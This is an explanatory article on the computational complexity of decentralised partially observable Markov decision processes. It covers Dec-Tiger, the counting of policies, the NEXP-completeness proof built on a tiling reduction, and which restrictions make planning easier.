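# Decentralised partially observable decision problems: how hard they are, and when agents need memory

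## The decision model: shared reward, private observations

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team whose members share one reward but not their information. At each step, every agent chooses an action using only what it has observed so far. The agents' combined actions affect how the environment changes and how much reward the team earns. An agent can be anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a robot, a network router or a person.

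*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of robots that clear rubbish from an office building. Each robot knows its own battery level but not its partner's, sees only the bins nearby, and cannot carry a large bin without help. An engineer might be able to write sensible rules for one such robot. Predicting how two sets of rules will work together is much harder, so researchers look for methods that compute the rules from a description of the problem.

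Before the agents start acting, a central planner who knows the whole model computes a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) for each of them. Each agent then follows its policy alone, knowing its partners' policies but not what they are seeing or doing. Most of the theory concerns how much computation the planner needs and how much of its past each agent has to remember to act well.

### Origins in team theory and control

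The economists Jacob Marschak (1955) and Roy Radner (1962) studied teams whose members share a goal, have different information and each decide once. Control theorists reached a similar problem by studying machines with more than one controller. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a very small example of the problem, which they have studied ever since.

A number comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees it exactly and may shift it. The second controller sees the shifted number through random noise of standard deviation 1 and subtracts its best estimate of that number. The team's penalty is $k^2$ times the square of the shift, plus the square of whatever is left after the subtraction. The dynamics are linear, the penalty is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, so linear policies would be optimal if the second controller also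 knew what the first had seen. Witsenhausen showed that without that knowledge a nonlinear pair of policies can do better. The first controller can push the number towards one of several well-separated values, which the second can tell apart despite the noise, so the shift also conveys information to the second controller.

In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) proved exactly when this happens, which had been an open question. For $\sigma$ up to one half, linear policies are optimal at every positive $k$. Above one half, they are optimal only if $k$ is at least a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. Witsenhausen's example, with $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$, is well below it. Below the threshold, no finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities describes an optimal policy for the first controller, even though the problem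 has only two controllers who each act once. Lu and Li do not claim that simpler policies perform noticeably worse.

*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2009) traces the general, many-step model to a 1971 paper, also by Witsenhausen. Computer scientists now use a version with finite sets of states, actions and observations, which dates from around 2000. Its standard reference is *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues).

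### The components

A Dec-POMDP consists of the following parts.

- A finite set of $n$ agents.
- A finite set $S$ of states. A state is a full description of the surroundings at one moment, and in general no agent sees it.
- For each agent $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of actions. One action from every agent makes up a joint action $a$.
- A transition function, which gives the probability $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$ that the state becomes $s'$ when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$.
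- A reward function $R(s, a)$, which gives one number for the whole team.
- For each agent $i$, a finite set $O_i$ of observations. One observation for every agent makes up a joint observation $o$.
- An observation function, which gives the probability $\Pr(o \mid a, s')$ of each joint observation after joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- A horizon $h$, the number of steps for which the team acts.
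- A probability distribution $b_0$ over the starting state.

At each step all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The team earns $R(s,a)$, the state changes, and each agent receives its own component of the new joint observation and nothing else. The planner's aim is to maximise the expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

When the team acts forever, a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

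The agents do not see the reward, although reinforcement learning agents usually do. A reward can reveal something about the state, and Oliehoek and Amato want agents to learn only through their observations. A modeller who wants the agents to see rewards has to include them in the observation sets. Messages also have to arrive through observations, because the model has no separate channel for them. For example, if one agent can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark, they can communicate through the state.

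Because the agents share a single reward function, "the best joint policy" is well defined. If each agent has its own reward function, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, and the planner has to look for an equilibrium among competing interests instead.

### Dec-Tiger

The usual small example is Dec-Tiger. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) adapted it from an older puzzle for one agent. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. At every step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. The six rows below give the rewards for all nine joint actions, since the two agents are interchangeable.

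| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens right | +9 | −101 |

If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Both therefore hear correctly with probability 0.7225, they hear different sides with probability 0.255, and both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door, each agent hears "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the game continues. An agent that listens while its partner opens a door cannot tell that this has happened, because it still hears "left" or "right" as usual, even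 though the sound gives no information about the tiger's position.

The rewards in this table depend heavily on whether the agents agree. Two agents that open the tiger's door together lose 50, while two that open different doors lose 100, the second-worst result in the table. Even an agent that is fairly sure where the tiger is has to consider what its partner may have heard, because a partner with the opposite impression could open the other door and turn a likely gain into a loss of 100.

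### MDPs, POMDPs and Dec-MDPs

Several older models are special cases of the Dec-POMDP. With only one agent, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard description of a single decision-maker with imperfect sensors. If that agent's observation also always determines the state, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent can choose its action based on the current state alone. A team in which every member sees the full state is hardly more complicated than an MDP, because a planner can treat the team as a single agent that chooses every member's action.

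A Dec-MDP lies between full observability and the general case. Bernstein and colleagues define it through joint observability, which for two agents means that there is a function $J$ such that $J(o_1, o_2) = s'$ whenever the observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ can occur together in state $s'$. Together, the observations determine the state, though a single agent may know only part of it. For example, robots form a Dec-MDP if each knows its own position exactly and the state consists only of their positions. Dec-Tiger is not a Dec-MDP, because even when both agents have listened once and both have heard the tiger on the left, there is still a 3% chance that it is on the right.

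Joint observability does not mean that the agents share their observations. If they could broadcast their observations instantly and without penalty, the team would be a single POMDP agent that received the joint observations. That problem would have the same list of components as the Dec-POMDP, which is why Oliehoek and Amato call the traditional definition underspecified. An extra rule makes the problem decentralised by allowing each agent's action to depend only on its own observations and past actions.

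### What is Markov and what is not

The word "Markov" in the name refers to the hidden state. A description has the Markov property if it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. For the state of a Dec-POMDP this means

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Someone who could see the state would gain nothing by remembering how it came about.

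An agent's observations need not have this property. Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened twice. An agent that heard "left, left" should put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 97%, and the probability of hearing "left" again at 83% if both agents listen once more. For an agent that heard "right, left", both probabilities are 50%. The latest observation is the same in both cases, but the earlier one changes the forecast.

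A lone agent in a POMDP can fix this by keeping a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and updating it at every step. To do the update, the agent needs to know the last action taken. In a Dec-POMDP that is a joint action, made up of every agent's action, and each agent knows only its own part. The 97% above came from assuming that the partner had been listening all along. If the partner had opened a door at the second step, the right figure would have been 50%.

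### Policies with and without memory

The latest observation may leave out something useful, so in general a policy can depend on an agent's whole past. An agent's local history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. A local policy maps each possible local history to an action, and a joint policy is a collection of local policies, one per agent. Policies may also be random, giving a probability to each action. However, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis showed in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2008) that when the horizon is finite, at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic, so a planner loses nothing by ignoring random ones. Under a deterministic policy, an agent can work out its past actions from its past observations, so the policy only needs to map sequences of observations to actions.

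For Dec-Tiger with three steps, Oliehoek and Amato draw an optimal policy of this kind as a tree. Both agents listen twice. An agent that heard the tiger on the same side both times then opens the other door, and an agent that heard it once on each side listens again. The reward table implies a total reward of −4 for the first two steps and an average of 9.19 for the last, or about 5.19 overall. The agents open the treasure door together in 52% of runs and open different doors in about 3%.

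A reactive policy uses only the current observation, though authors differ on whether it may also use the time step. If it can't, an agent in Dec-Tiger that hears "left" must do the same thing after the first sound as after the second. Knowing the time step does not help much here, however. If both agents listen twice and then choose a door using only the last sound, they expect to lose 12.175 on that final step, because they hear different sides more than a quarter of the time. Listening a third time instead would lose 2. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use history, but adds that they can be optimal in some simpler classes of problem. He also notes that some researchers call them "Markov" policies. The name is somewhat misleading, because the observation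 they rely on usually lacks the Markov property.

An open-loop policy ignores observations and chooses actions based only on the time step. In Dec-Tiger, opening a door without using observations gives an average reward of −15 even if both agents open the same door, so the best open-loop policy is to listen at every step, for a total reward of −6 over three steps.

### Counting the policies

Since some optimal joint policy is deterministic and there are finitely many of these, a planner could in principle evaluate them all and keep the best. How many are there? Before its first action an agent has seen nothing, which gives one observation history. Before its second it has one of $|O_i|$ histories, before its third one of $|O_i|^2$, and so on up to $|O_i|^{h-1}$. The sum of these is $(|O_i|^h - 1)/(|O_i| - 1)$. A deterministic policy chooses one of $|A_i|$ actions for each history, so agent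 $i$ has

$$|A_i|^{\frac{|O_i|^h - 1}{|O_i| - 1}}$$

policies, and the number of joint policies is the product over the agents. The horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent.

In Dec-Tiger, each agent has three actions and two observations. Over two steps, each agent has $3^3 = 27$ possible policies, which gives $27^2 = 729$ joint policies. Restricting the agents' memory sharply reduces the number of policies when the horizon is longer than two steps.

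| Horizon | Open-loop | Reactive, with time step | History-dependent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 81 | 729 | 729 |
| 3 | 729 | 59,049 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 4,782,969 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | 531,441 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ | about 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ |

Dec-Tiger is tiny for a problem of this kind. In another benchmark, two robots push boxes around a small grid, and each robot has four actions and five observations. Oliehoek and Amato put the number of joint policies for that benchmark at about $10^{4703}$ at horizon 6.

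Amato uses counts like these to convey why Dec-POMDPs are harder than POMDPs. The counts show that exhaustive search is hopeless, but they do not explain the difference in difficulty. If the two agents in Dec-Tiger could pool their observations, they would act as a single agent with nine joint actions and four joint observations. At horizon 3, that agent would have $9^{21}$ policies, about $10^{20}$, while the separated agents have fewer than five million joint policies. The pooled agent could follow any of those joint policies, yet its problem belongs to a class that theorists believe to be easier. The extra difficulty must therefore come from requiring each agent to act only on its own observations, even though this constraint reduces the number of policies to search.

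### Measuring difficulty

Stating that precisely requires some terms from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The theory deals with yes/no questions, so we replace the search for a best joint policy with the question of whether any joint policy has an expected total reward of at least $K$. For Dec-Tiger with three steps, the answer is yes at $K = 5$ and no at $K = 6$. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question, because anyone who knew that policy's value could compare it with $K$.

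P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Complexity theorists treat polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is practical.

NP contains the problems for which a machine could guess a solution and check it in polynomial time. The classic example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are exponentially many to try. No real machine guesses correctly every time, and the best known ways of simulating a machine that does take exponential time in the worst case.

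PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long the computation takes.

EXP allows exponential time, up to $2^{n^k}$ steps for an input of size $n$ and some constant $k$.

NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. It contains the problems for which a machine could guess a solution, possibly an exponentially long one, and check it in exponential time. A joint policy written out in full is such a guess, with one entry for every history of every agent.

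Each class in the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP too. Most of them believe that P also differs from NP, and EXP from NEXP, but neither has been proved.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick procedure that converts any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone who can solve B can then solve A, so B is at least as hard as A, apart from the work of converting the instance. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. If it also belongs to the class, it is complete for the class and is one of the hardest problems in it.

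The MDP is P-complete. The POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, under the same condition, the Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete even with only two agents.

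## Why finding the best joint policy is provably intractable

### Teams that decide only once

A team problem can be hard to solve even if each agent acts only once, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (1982). They considered two agents who each receive one observation and make one decision, without communicating. A table lists the acceptable pairs of decisions for each pair of observations. The question is whether the agents can agree in advance on rules that always produce an acceptable pair.

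Someone who saw both observations would only have to look up an acceptable pair of decisions in the table. For separated agents, the problem is NP-complete once one agent has at least two possible decisions and the other has at least three. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this with a fairly elaborate construction, but a simpler one also works. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true. One agent sees the name of a variable and answers "true" or "false". The other sees a clause and picks one of its three parts. Their answers are unacceptable only if the chosen part is false under the first agent's answer, for example if the first agent sees c and answers "true" while the second picks "not c". Rules that never fail exist exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists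 is the NP-complete problem 3SAT, so the team's problem is at least as hard.

If both agents have only two decisions, each forbidden combination amounts to a clause with two parts, and an algorithm can check in linear time whether all the clauses can be satisfied. But *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) showed that adding a third agent with two decisions makes the problem NP-complete again, as does asking two agents to maximise their chance of success instead of guaranteeing it. In the paper's example, two sensors each send one bit to a central processor, which accepts a hypothesis only if both bits are 1. Choosing the best rules for the sensors is NP-complete even when anyone who saw both measurements could always identify the true hypothesis.

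Tsitsiklis and Athans also explain that it is relatively easy to find a pair of rules that neither agent can improve by changing its own rule alone. Finding the best pair is hard because there may be many such pairs, and there is no simple test for whether a given one is the best for the team.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis pointed out in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (1986) that a single stage of decentralised control already contains a team decision of this kind, so the many-step problem is at least NP-hard. They also proved that Witsenhausen's two-controller problem becomes NP-complete when its random variables take finitely many values. This result helped explain why attempts to solve the problem by computer had failed.

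When each agent makes a single decision, its policy needs only one entry for each observation, and the problem's description already lists the observations. A nondeterministic machine can therefore guess the policies and check them in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. This argument fails when an agent acts many times, because its policy then needs an entry for each of exponentially many local histories.

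### The theorem

In the many-step problem, we are given a Dec-POMDP whose probabilities and rewards are fractions, a horizon $h$ smaller than the number of states, and a threshold $K$. We must decide whether some joint policy reaches a value of at least $K$. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. It remains NEXP-complete for Dec-MDPs, in which the agents' observations together determine the state.

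The limit on the horizon is needed only to show that the problem belongs to NEXP. A horizon of one million takes seven digits to write down, so without a limit a short description could require policies too long for a NEXP machine to guess. The problem is still NEXP-hard without the limit, because the general problem includes instances with short horizons. With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question for every instance.

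In the 2000 version of the theorem, Bernstein and colleagues needed three agents for the Dec-MDP result. They started with a two-agent Dec-POMDP and added an agent that saw the whole state but had only one action, which satisfied the definition of a Dec-MDP without changing the problem. For two-agent Dec-MDPs, they showed only that the problem was PSPACE-hard and in NEXP. The later version, with Robert Givan as an additional author, settled the two-agent case using a more complicated reduction.

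### Guessing and checking a joint policy

To show that the problem belongs to NEXP, Bernstein and colleagues let the machine guess a joint policy, written as one table per agent. Since the horizon is smaller than the number of states, the tables are at most exponentially long.

Once the machine has fixed the joint policy, it only has to evaluate it. It goes through every sequence of joint observations, works out the probability of each state along the way, and adds up the expected rewards. For Dec-Tiger with three steps, each agent's table has seven entries, and there are 21 joint histories to check: one at the start, four after the first step and sixteen after the second. The table size and the number of joint histories both grow exponentially with the horizon, but no faster.

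A planner for a single POMDP agent needs much less memory. It can find the best action after one history, keep only the resulting value, and reuse the memory for the next history, because its choice after one history does not constrain its choice after another. In a decentralised problem, these choices are linked. In Dec-Tiger, for example, an agent that has heard "left" must act the same way whether its partner heard "left" or "right". The planner's choice for one joint history therefore applies to others too, and nobody knows a general way to avoid keeping track of exponentially many linked choices.

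### From tilings to teams

Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is also NEXP-hard by reducing the tiling problem, which was already known to be NEXP-complete, to it. In the tiling problem, we have an $n$ by $n$ board and a finite set of tile types, with an unlimited supply of each. One list gives the pairs of types that may be horizontal neighbours, and another gives the pairs that may be vertical neighbours. The question is whether we can fill the board without breaking these rules, with a tile of type tile-0 at location $(0,0)$.

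The instance gives $n$ in binary, so a short description can specify an enormous board. A side of $2^{100}$ takes 101 binary digits to write, but the board has $2^{200}$ squares, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. A board this large can record a long computation. Each row represents the contents of a machine's memory at one step, and the rules force each row to follow from the one before, so the problem is NEXP-complete.

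The reduction turns the tiling instance into a team problem in which the agents must answer as if from the same complete tiling. In the 2000 version, the environment draws two locations at random, one bit at a time, and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile type for its own location. If the locations are the same, the types must match. If they are neighbours, the types must be an allowed pair. An agent shown $(0,0)$ must name tile-0. The team receives 0 if its answers meet these conditions and −1 otherwise.

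With a threshold of zero, the team succeeds only if it never fails on a pair of locations that has a positive probability. Asking both agents about the same location forces them to use the same tiling, and asking them about neighbouring locations forces that tiling to obey the rules.

The state of the Dec-POMDP cannot store the two locations, because each has $n^2$ possible values and a polynomial-time reduction can list only a number of states polynomial in the number of digits of $n$. The agents can remember their locations, however, because their local histories contain every bit they have seen. A policy table with an entry for every location would be exponentially long, but the reduction doesn't have to write it out, because the question is only whether a good enough policy exists.

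While the environment draws the bits, the 2000 version records in the state whether the locations are equal, neighbouring or further apart, and hides this record from both agents. A Dec-MDP does not allow that, because the agents' observations together must determine the state. But if the agents saw the record before answering, they could choose answers to suit the relationship and pass the test without having a consistent tiling. The later reduction therefore makes them answer first and works out the relationship afterwards.

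### The five phases

Each location consists of $2\log_2 n$ bits, with the bits of the $x$-coordinate before those of the $y$-coordinate and the least significant bit of each first. (Bernstein and colleagues assume that $n$ is a power of two and explain in an appendix how to handle other sizes.)

In the one-step **select** phase, the environment picks a random bit position for each agent and a random value for that bit. The state will keep only these two location bits. Each agent sees the position and value chosen for its partner, but not those chosen for itself.

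In the **generate** phase, the environment draws the remaining bits at random. It shows each agent its own location one bit at a time, and each new bit replaces the previous one in the state.

In the **query** phase, each agent names a tile type for its location. The state stores both answers, but each agent sees only its own.

In the **echo** phase, the agents repeat their locations bit by bit, and the team loses 1 if either agent gets its selected bit wrong. Meanwhile, a simple automaton (a machine with a small, fixed set of internal states) reads the repeated bits and computes how the locations are related. It needs little memory because the least significant bits come first. Adding 1 to a binary number turns any 1s at the end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. So agent 2's $x$-coordinate is one more than agent 1's exactly when the pairs of bits are (1,0)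 zero or more times, then (0,1) once, then equal for the remaining bits. Both agents can see the automaton's state, but by then they can no longer change their tiles.

In the **test** phase, the team receives 0 if the stored tile types obey every rule that applies to the two locations, and −1 otherwise. No rule applies to locations that are neither equal nor neighbours.

The process takes $4\log_2 n + 4$ steps, which is 404 for a board with sides of $2^{100}$. The number of states grows roughly as $(\log n)^5$ times the square of the number of tile types.

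### A two-by-two board

In a small example, a 2×2 board is tiled in white and black, and neighbouring squares must have different colours. White is tile-0, so it must go at $(0,0)$. The only consistent tiling has white at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and black at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each location has two bits, $x$ and then $y$, and the process lasts eight steps. The table shows one possible run in which both agents follow this tiling.

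| Phase | Steps | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Select | 1 | Sees that its partner's $y$ is 1 | Sees that its partner's $x$ is 0 |
| Generate | 3 | Receives 0, then 1 | Receives 1, then 1 |
| Query | 1 | Answers "black" for (0,1) | Answers "white" for (1,1) |
| Echo | 2 | Repeats 0, then 1 | Repeats 1, then 1 |
| Test | 1 | Waits | Waits |

In the first echo step, the environment checks agent 1's bit and the automaton reads the pair (0,1). In the second, the environment checks agent 2's bit and the automaton reads (1,1). From these pairs, the automaton determines that agent 2's location is one step along from agent 1's in the $x$ direction. Black next to white is allowed, so the total reward is 0. The total reward is also 0 for every other pair of locations.

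Now suppose vertical neighbours must both be white, while horizontal neighbours must still differ. No tiling satisfies both rules, because every square has a vertical neighbour and would have to be white.

A single agent that saw both locations would still never lose anything. It could answer "white, black" for horizontal neighbours and "white, white" for vertical neighbours or identical locations. These answers could not all come from one board, but the agent only has to make two tiles fit at a time. Separated agents can't do this because neither knows which location its partner sees.

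### Why the agents cannot cheat

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can follow it, repeat their locations accurately and never incur a penalty. The harder half of the proof shows the converse, that if some joint policy never incurs a penalty, then a consistent tiling exists.

Both agents must then report their bits correctly in the echo phase. Suppose agent 1 misreports a bit after some history. That history doesn't reveal which of agent 1's bits the environment is checking, so it also occurs in runs where the environment checks the misreported bit. In those runs the team loses 1, which contradicts the assumption.

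Agent 2 knows which of agent 1's bits the environment will check, and agent 1 can see the automaton's state, which depends partly on agent 2's echoes. Agent 2 might therefore be able to use its echoes to tell agent 1 which bits will be checked. The proof rules this out by going through the bits in order. As long as all the earlier echoes were honest, they depended only on agent 2's location and could not carry that information.

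The next step deals with the bit that each agent sees of its partner's location. Some agent must see this bit, because the problem is a Dec-MDP, and the agent being checked can't, so its partner does. The partner therefore learns something about the location the other agent is answering about. Bernstein and colleagues call a query "dangerous" for an agent if the bit it has seen matches the same bit of its own location, since its partner may then have the same location as far as the agent knows. In the run above, agent 1's query is dangerous because both $y$-coordinates are 1, but agent 2's is not, because its own $x$ is 1 and it knows that its partner's is 0.

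When both agents have the same location, both queries are dangerous and their answers must match. Each agent may have seen any bit of that location, and every combination is possible. Each of agent 1's possible answers must therefore match every one of agent 2's, so all dangerous queries about that location must receive the same tile type, whichever agent answers and whichever bit it has seen. Across all locations, these answers define a single tiling.

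That tiling must also be consistent. Horizontal neighbours have the same $y$-coordinate and vertical neighbours have the same $x$-coordinate, so neighbouring locations always have a bit in common. In some runs, the environment selects a shared bit for both agents. Both queries are then dangerous, so both answers come from the tiling, and the team loses 1 if the answers break a rule. The test also forces both agents to answer tile-0 when they are both at $(0,0)$. A joint policy that never incurs a penalty therefore gives a consistent tiling.

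In the impossible two-by-two example, the agents can reduce their losses but cannot avoid them. Suppose both use white where $x = 0$ and black where $x = 1$. They fail only when agent 1 has $(1,0)$ and agent 2 has $(1,1)$, which happens with probability 1/16, so their expected total is −1/16.

They can improve on this by using the bits they see. Agent 1 can switch to white at $(1,0)$ if it sees that its partner's $y$ is 1, since the partner must then be somewhere else. Agent 2 can switch to white at $(1,1)$ if it sees that its partner's $y$ is 0. The agents now pass when both see a $y$ bit, which raises the expected total to −3/64. If either sees the shared $x$ bit instead, that agent's query is dangerous, so it must stay with black and the team fails.

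### Questioning two separated provers

Bernstein and colleagues relate their theorem to earlier work on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions provers with unlimited computing power. If there are two provers who cannot communicate, the verifier can ask them related questions and reject their claim if the answers are inconsistent, much as police might question two suspects in separate rooms.

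*Lecture 26*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, gives the formal definition. The verifier uses randomness and runs in polynomial time. The provers can communicate with the verifier but not with one another. If the correct answer is yes, the provers can convince the verifier of this with probability 1. If the correct answer is no, no strategy lets them convince the verifier that it is yes with probability greater than one half. In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that NEXP is exactly the set of problems that have such proofs.

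The agents in the tiling reduction correspond to the provers, and the environment corresponds to the verifier. A joint policy is the strategy the provers agree on before questioning starts. In both settings, a few short questions can test an exponentially long object because the agents or provers are separated. A single prover could adjust each answer to fit its earlier ones, but separated provers have to decide in advance how they will answer.

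The description of a Dec-MDP has to list every state separately, and a polynomial number of states gives the environment only a logarithmic number of bits of memory. That is too little to store both questions and compare them directly, as the verifier in an interactive proof can, so the agents have to repeat their locations.

Another difference is that a false claim in an interactive proof fails at least half the time, while in the tiling reduction a joint policy based on a tiling with one flaw might fail for only one pair of locations out of $n^4$. The reduction therefore separates an expected reward of exactly 0 from one that may be extremely close to 0, which is not enough to show that finding an approximately optimal joint policy is hard.

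### What is proved and what is assumed

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of the Dec-POMDP problem, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption. P is known to differ from NEXP, so some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm. Every problem in NEXP reduces to the Dec-POMDP problem in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs would solve those problems in polynomial time too, which is impossible.

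The same reasoning gives a slightly stronger result. Every problem in EXP reduces to the Dec-POMDP problem, so for some constant $c > 0$, any algorithm that solves the Dec-POMDP problem needs at least $2^{N^c}$ steps on some inputs of size $N$, for infinitely many $N$. By contrast, even the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for POMDPs depends on the unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

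If EXP differs from NEXP, Dec-POMDPs are harder still, requiring more than exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm could then solve every instance within $2^{N^k}$ steps, however large the constant $k$.

Straightforward search through the joint policies takes doubly exponential time. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that any algorithm would "most likely" need that long. In the later version of their paper, they claim only that the problem takes more than exponential time if EXP differs from NEXP, which is a much weaker claim. For example, a running time of $2^{N^{\log N}}$ is more than exponential, because it eventually exceeds $2^{N^k}$ for every fixed $k$, but it grows much more slowly than $2^{2^N}$.

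Whether EXP differs from NEXP was still an open question in late 2026. It is difficult partly because a proof that they differ would also prove that P differs from NP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis state the equivalent claim that if P equals NP, then EXP equals NEXP. Any problem in NEXP can be padded by adding exponentially many blank symbols to the end of each input. The original machine's running time is polynomial in the length of the padded input, so the padded problem belongs to NP. If P equals NP, a deterministic algorithm can solve the padded problem in polynomial time. That time is exponential in the length of the original input, so the original problem belongs to EXP.

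Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still treat P ≠ NP as an assumption in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They wrote after AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The algorithms take at most $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps on a formula with $n$ variables, which is faster than $2^{cn}$ for any constant $c > 0$ but still far from polynomial.

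*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, November 2026) proved that an ordinary machine can simulate $t$ steps of a guessing machine in $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps. This does not settle whether EXP equals NEXP. For a NEXP machine that runs for $2^n$ steps, the exponent falls from about $2^n$ to about $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, so the simulation still takes doubly exponential time. Showing that the two classes are equal would require reducing this exponent to a fixed power of $n$. Progress towards showing that they differ has also been limited. The separations the paper cites between guessing machines and ordinary ones apply only to running times that are linear or barely longer.

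### What worst-case hardness means for a particular task

The theorem concerns a collection of problems with no limit on their size. It implies that any algorithm that solves all of them must be slow on some, but it does not identify which practical tasks are among the slow ones. Asking whether a single task takes polynomial time makes no sense, because its size is fixed. For example, three-step Dec-Tiger belongs to this NEXP-complete problem class once unused states are added so that it has more states than steps, yet a computer can easily check every joint policy.

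Large instances can be easy too, including some that come from the tiling reduction. If neighbouring tiles must have different colours, the agents can solve a board with sides of $2^{100}$ by answering "white" when $x + y$ is even and "black" when it is odd. Each agent's policy would be far too long to write out as a table, but the rule that generates it is short. A planner that detected the pattern would not need to search.

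Tsitsiklis and Athans raised the same caution about their NP-completeness results, acknowledging that an algorithm's average performance may matter more in practice than its worst case. But average performance is hard to analyse, and they argued that a hardness result is still a useful guide to which research questions are worth pursuing. For example, letting agents exchange messages they do not strictly need may be sensible, because the extra communication can make planning much easier.

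In the theorem's hard instances, each agent receives a long piece of private information that its partner cannot see but may need to take into account. The agents must coordinate their answers for every combination of this information, and the threshold rules out even rare mistakes. A task may be much easier if the agents share most of what they know or if an occasional mismatch is acceptable.

The hard instances also require memory. By the query phase, an agent's current observation no longer shows its location, so the agent must remember the bits it saw earlier. An agent with a reactive policy would get its selected bit wrong half the time in the echo phase, even if it knew the time step. The best reactive policy is easier to find, since its table is short enough to guess in polynomial time, but on these instances it would do poorly compared with a policy that uses history.

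## Which restrictions make the problem easier

A restriction lowers the worst-case complexity of planning only if it excludes hard instances like those that come from the tiling problem. Several restrictions that sound helpful leave these instances almost unchanged. The restrictions that do make planning easier either limit how the agents can affect one another or let them share more of what they know.

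### Accepting an approximate solution

Approximating the best value to within a fixed amount, such as 0.4, is no easier than finding it exactly. The tiling reduction shows this, because rewards can be as large as we like. Every run in that reduction has a probability of at least $1/n^6$, so a joint policy that ever fails has an expected total of at most $-1/n^6$. If we multiply all the penalties by $n^6$, the best expected total is either exactly 0 or at most −1. The description stays short, since $n^6$ takes only 601 binary digits to write for a board with sides of $2^{100}$. A method that always estimated the best value to within 0.4 could tell the two cases apart and so solve the tiling problem.

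The more interesting errors are those that are small compared with the range of possible rewards. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, modelled agents as the provers in an interactive proof. The provers can always convince the verifier of a true claim but succeed with a false one at most half the time, so estimating their best chance of success to within 0.2 is enough to decide any problem in NEXP. Rabinovich and colleagues concluded that approximation cannot lower some of the complexity bounds. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite them as having shown that even approximating the best joint policy of a Dec-MDP remains at the NEXP level of difficulty.

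These results concern guarantees that hold for every instance, which many practical methods do not offer. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) calls these local methods. They produce something weaker, such as a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. The paper describes local methods based on deep neural networks as suitable for almost any application that is not safety-critical.

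### Goal states and infinite horizons

Many teams have a definite aim, such as assembling a machine or meeting at some location. In Goldman and Zilberstein's goal-oriented Dec-MDPs, every action has a cost and the team earns an extra reward if it is in a goal state at the final step. The problem is still NEXP-complete. Their proof adds a goal state to the end of the tiling reduction. The agents reach it only if their tiles pass the test, and they still have to remember their locations.

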